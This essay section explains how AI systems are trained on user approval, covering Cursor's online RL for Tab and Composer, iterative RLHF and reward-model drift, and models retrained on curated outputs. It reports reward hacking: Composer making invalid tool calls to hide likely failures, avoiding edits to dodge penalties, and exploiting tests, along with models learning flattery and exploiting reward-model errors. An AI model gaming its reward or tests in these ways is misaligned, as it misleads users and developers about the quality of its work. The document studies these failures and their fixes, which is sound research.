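Coding assistants depend heavily on such decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and for each one it can make a suggestion or stay silent. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

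$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to suggest only if $p$ is above 25%. GitHub's rival product Copilot had used a separate selection model for this, according to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. It skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a later Copilot model that also trained on rewards and penalties.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, programmers dismissed about 30% fewer suggestions.

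This is some evidence that the model hasn't started making too few suggestions overall, but it could still make too few in particular situations. The training method samples the model's actions at random, which works like random approval for borderline suggestions. But once the model almost never makes suggestions in some type of file, Cursor gets few ratings that could show programmers would have welcomed them. Cursor could check by showing a small, known share of the suggestions the model would normally withhold.

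The method needs ratings of the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor released a new version and collected data for the next one every 1.5 to 2 hours. This schedule avoids most of the label delay that lenders face.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor can release a new version of it every five hours. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays is a better label than a click on "accept", because the programmer has had time to find out whether it works.

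Composer also learned two faults from the loop, both from outputs that couldn't receive a bad rating. One involved the calls Composer makes to tools that read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then left out of the data. A bank would have the same problem if it deleted records of loans with incomplete paperwork and its staff began leaving the paperwork incomplete for their worst borrowers. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

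The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify the task instead of attempting a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor couldn't have detected this from ratings of the remaining edits, which might even have improved. It noticed because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, much as a bank monitors the mix of its applicants, and it changed the reward.

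### Does the reward model fit what the model writes now?

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. As training changes the language model's answers, the reward model's scores become less reliable. Wolf and colleagues tested whether new ratings solve this. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, treated its ratings as correct, and trained much smaller reward models to predict them. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, refitted the small reward model and trained a language model on its scores.

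With only one round of ratings, the true score of the language model's answers fell below zero once they had moved far enough from the original model's answers. With repeated rounds, the true score stayed positive and the gap between predicted and true scores narrowed. Fresh ratings therefore corrected the reward model's mistakes, although most methods gained little after the third round and a small gap remained after the fourth.

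Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest round's comparisons, or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. Restarting the language model from its original version each round also helped a lot. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it had often already learned to exploit errors in the old reward model, and training with a better reward model couldn't correct this.

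The simulated rater was right by definition, so the experiment could not test for faults that raters share or reproduce the GPT-4o problem, in which users approved of the fault.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that ordinary training ignores how the language model's answers affect the next reward model, which is trained on them. If the language model exploits an error in the reward model's scores, retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce the error. In a small simulation with a known best answer, the standard method first moved towards that answer and then drifted away. The drift was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted, and a larger one often helped considerably.

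One proposed remedy adjusts an answer's score for its expected effect on the next reward model. In the simplest practical version, the developer compares the answer's scores from the last two reward models. If the newer model scores it lower, the older one probably overrated it, so training should favour it less.

The researchers tried this on a small language model over 500 rounds, with another language model as the rater. A third model then compared answers to 817 questions. The version of the remedy with access to the rater's true preferences won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version won 55%, but 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. These results show that the remedy helps, but they don't show that the standard method had made the model steadily worse. The researchers also retrained only the reward model's final layer, which made it unusually limited.

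Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when models train on their own output in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and repeated the training for several rounds. When each model learned only by imitating its predecessor's text, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew substantially in only 12.

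Training on preferences gave different results. The researchers assumed that users always prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, and trained each model on that preference. Traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original.

The flattery example at the start of this section follows the same pattern. If every round restarts from the original model, the trained model gives the flattering answer 73% of the time in each round. If each round instead starts from the previous round's model and measures the penalty from there, the odds multiply by 2.7 each round, and the share rises to 88% in the second round and 95% in the third. Restarting therefore limits a bias but doesn't remove it. Real users may also stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, a possibility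 that the experiment by Roe and colleagues left out.

### Training on the outputs people pick

A developer can also train on approved outputs directly, without a reward model. Image generators often show four pictures and let the user choose one to enlarge, and at least one public dataset consists of pictures that users chose this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens if each new model learns only from such choices.

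Suppose a chatbot flatters in 20% of its answers. Users see two answers at a time, and if only one of them flatters, they pick it 60% of the time. If $p$ is the current share of flattering answers, the next model's share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times p(1-p)$$

The first term covers pairs in which both answers flatter. The share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 23% after one round, 64% after ten and 94% after twenty, even though the users' preference for flattery is fairly mild and never changes.

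Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, retraining on picked outputs raises the average reward, meaning how much the pickers like the outputs, until only the kinds they like best remain. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the variation in reward among the current outputs, so progress slows as variety disappears. With a very large number of outputs to choose from, $t$ rounds of picking have the same effect as one round of ordinary reward training with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for moving the model away from its starting point, so each round in effect weakens that penalty.

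In one experiment, researchers took a generator that drew ten kinds of object and retrained it on the images a program picked as most likely to show planes. The generator ended up drawing almost only planes. In another, the program picked the images a classifier could identify most confidently, whatever they showed. The mix of objects still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others.

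Mixing in original data limits the effect. If half of the chatbot's training data in each round came from the original mix, with 20% flattery, the share of flattering answers would settle at about 24% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move if users choose among four images and the picked images make up less than a quarter of the training data. In their experiment, a mix with one third picked images kept the ten kinds of images roughly equal, and the average reward still improved.

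This protection assumes that people pick what they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator from people who picked images to mislead it.

Users' tastes may also move towards what the model produces, as people's judgments did when they worked with a biased network in Glickman and Sharot's study. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topics they were writing about. They prove that if tastes drift this way and the model trains only on picked outputs, any output with a large enough initial advantage can come to dominate.

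In their main experiment, simulated users who initially preferred planes raised the share of planes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats shifted the mix toward cats instead. With 90% real images in each round, the mix stayed nearly even in both cases. These shifts aren't good evidence for the effect of drifting tastes, because the users already had a strong preference and Ferbach and colleagues got the same result with fixed tastes. Changing the speed of the drift also made no difference.

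The proof that real data leads to a single stable mix is also limited. At the experiment's settings, it applies only if picked images make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiment, the mix was stable with 10% picked images, which is far beyond the proof's limit, so the evidence for that result is only experimental.

Developers can need less real data if they choose it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rare kinds of image to make up at least 8% of the output. A mix of real images designed for this goal succeeded when it supplied one third of the training data, while an even mix failed when it supplied half. The designed mix cost about a third less than an even mix large enough to work. An employer uses the same idea when it keeps the last outcomes of a group it has stopped hiring.

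In all these loops, raters don't see the reward model's score, so they can't defer to it as GRADE's reviewers could. But training has shaped the outputs they judge to win their approval, and a chatbot can also agree with opinions the user has expressed. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before writing their own code, so the suggestion can influence what they write. To measure that influence, researchers could withhold suggestions at random and compare the code programmers write with and without them.

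### Tests instead of approval

For some tasks, a developer can replace approval with an outcome that a computer checks. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* describes how the company trained Composer 2.5 this way. The company removed a feature from a working program with many tests, then had the model write the feature again. The reward depended on whether the tests passed.

Judging a model's answers with tests solves several of the problems above. Flattery doesn't affect the results, and the tests don't have to be refitted as the model's answers change. Tests also supply the missing outcomes, because a developer can run ten attempts at a task and learn the result of each, while a user usually sees only one attempt.

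But tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions because its reward penalises complexity. Pulse 2.0 reports that Composer 2.5 also found new ways to exploit its tasks as it became more capable. In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are a useful safeguard because people who need working code will complain if the model cheats, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises its score. They also point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than a user.

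Their argument holds best when users can recognise a bad result. A programmer often finds out within the hour that an edit doesn't work. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job, they may need months to find out that the advice was bad, and the developer may never hear about it. This is probably why approval has worked better for Cursor than it did in the GPT-4o update, though Cursor also runs standard tests on each new version of Composer before release. For code, it seems better to train on approval and require independent tests before release, since a model then has to satisfy both.

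No test can check most answers in companionship, personal advice and much creative writing. Nie and colleagues give this as a reason why progress in social chat is harder to measure than in mathematics or programming. Users' later behaviour is one possible substitute. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But they warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from individual answers. People may also return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

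For these tasks, the best available label is probably a judgment from people other than the user. Trained raters can check an answer against written criteria without knowing whether the user liked it, and developers can give expert testers the power to stop a release. Some weeks after a conversation, developers could also ask a random sample of users what they did with the advice and how it turned out. The label delay would be long, and users who reply may differ from those who don't, so this data would have some of the same gaps as a lender's records.
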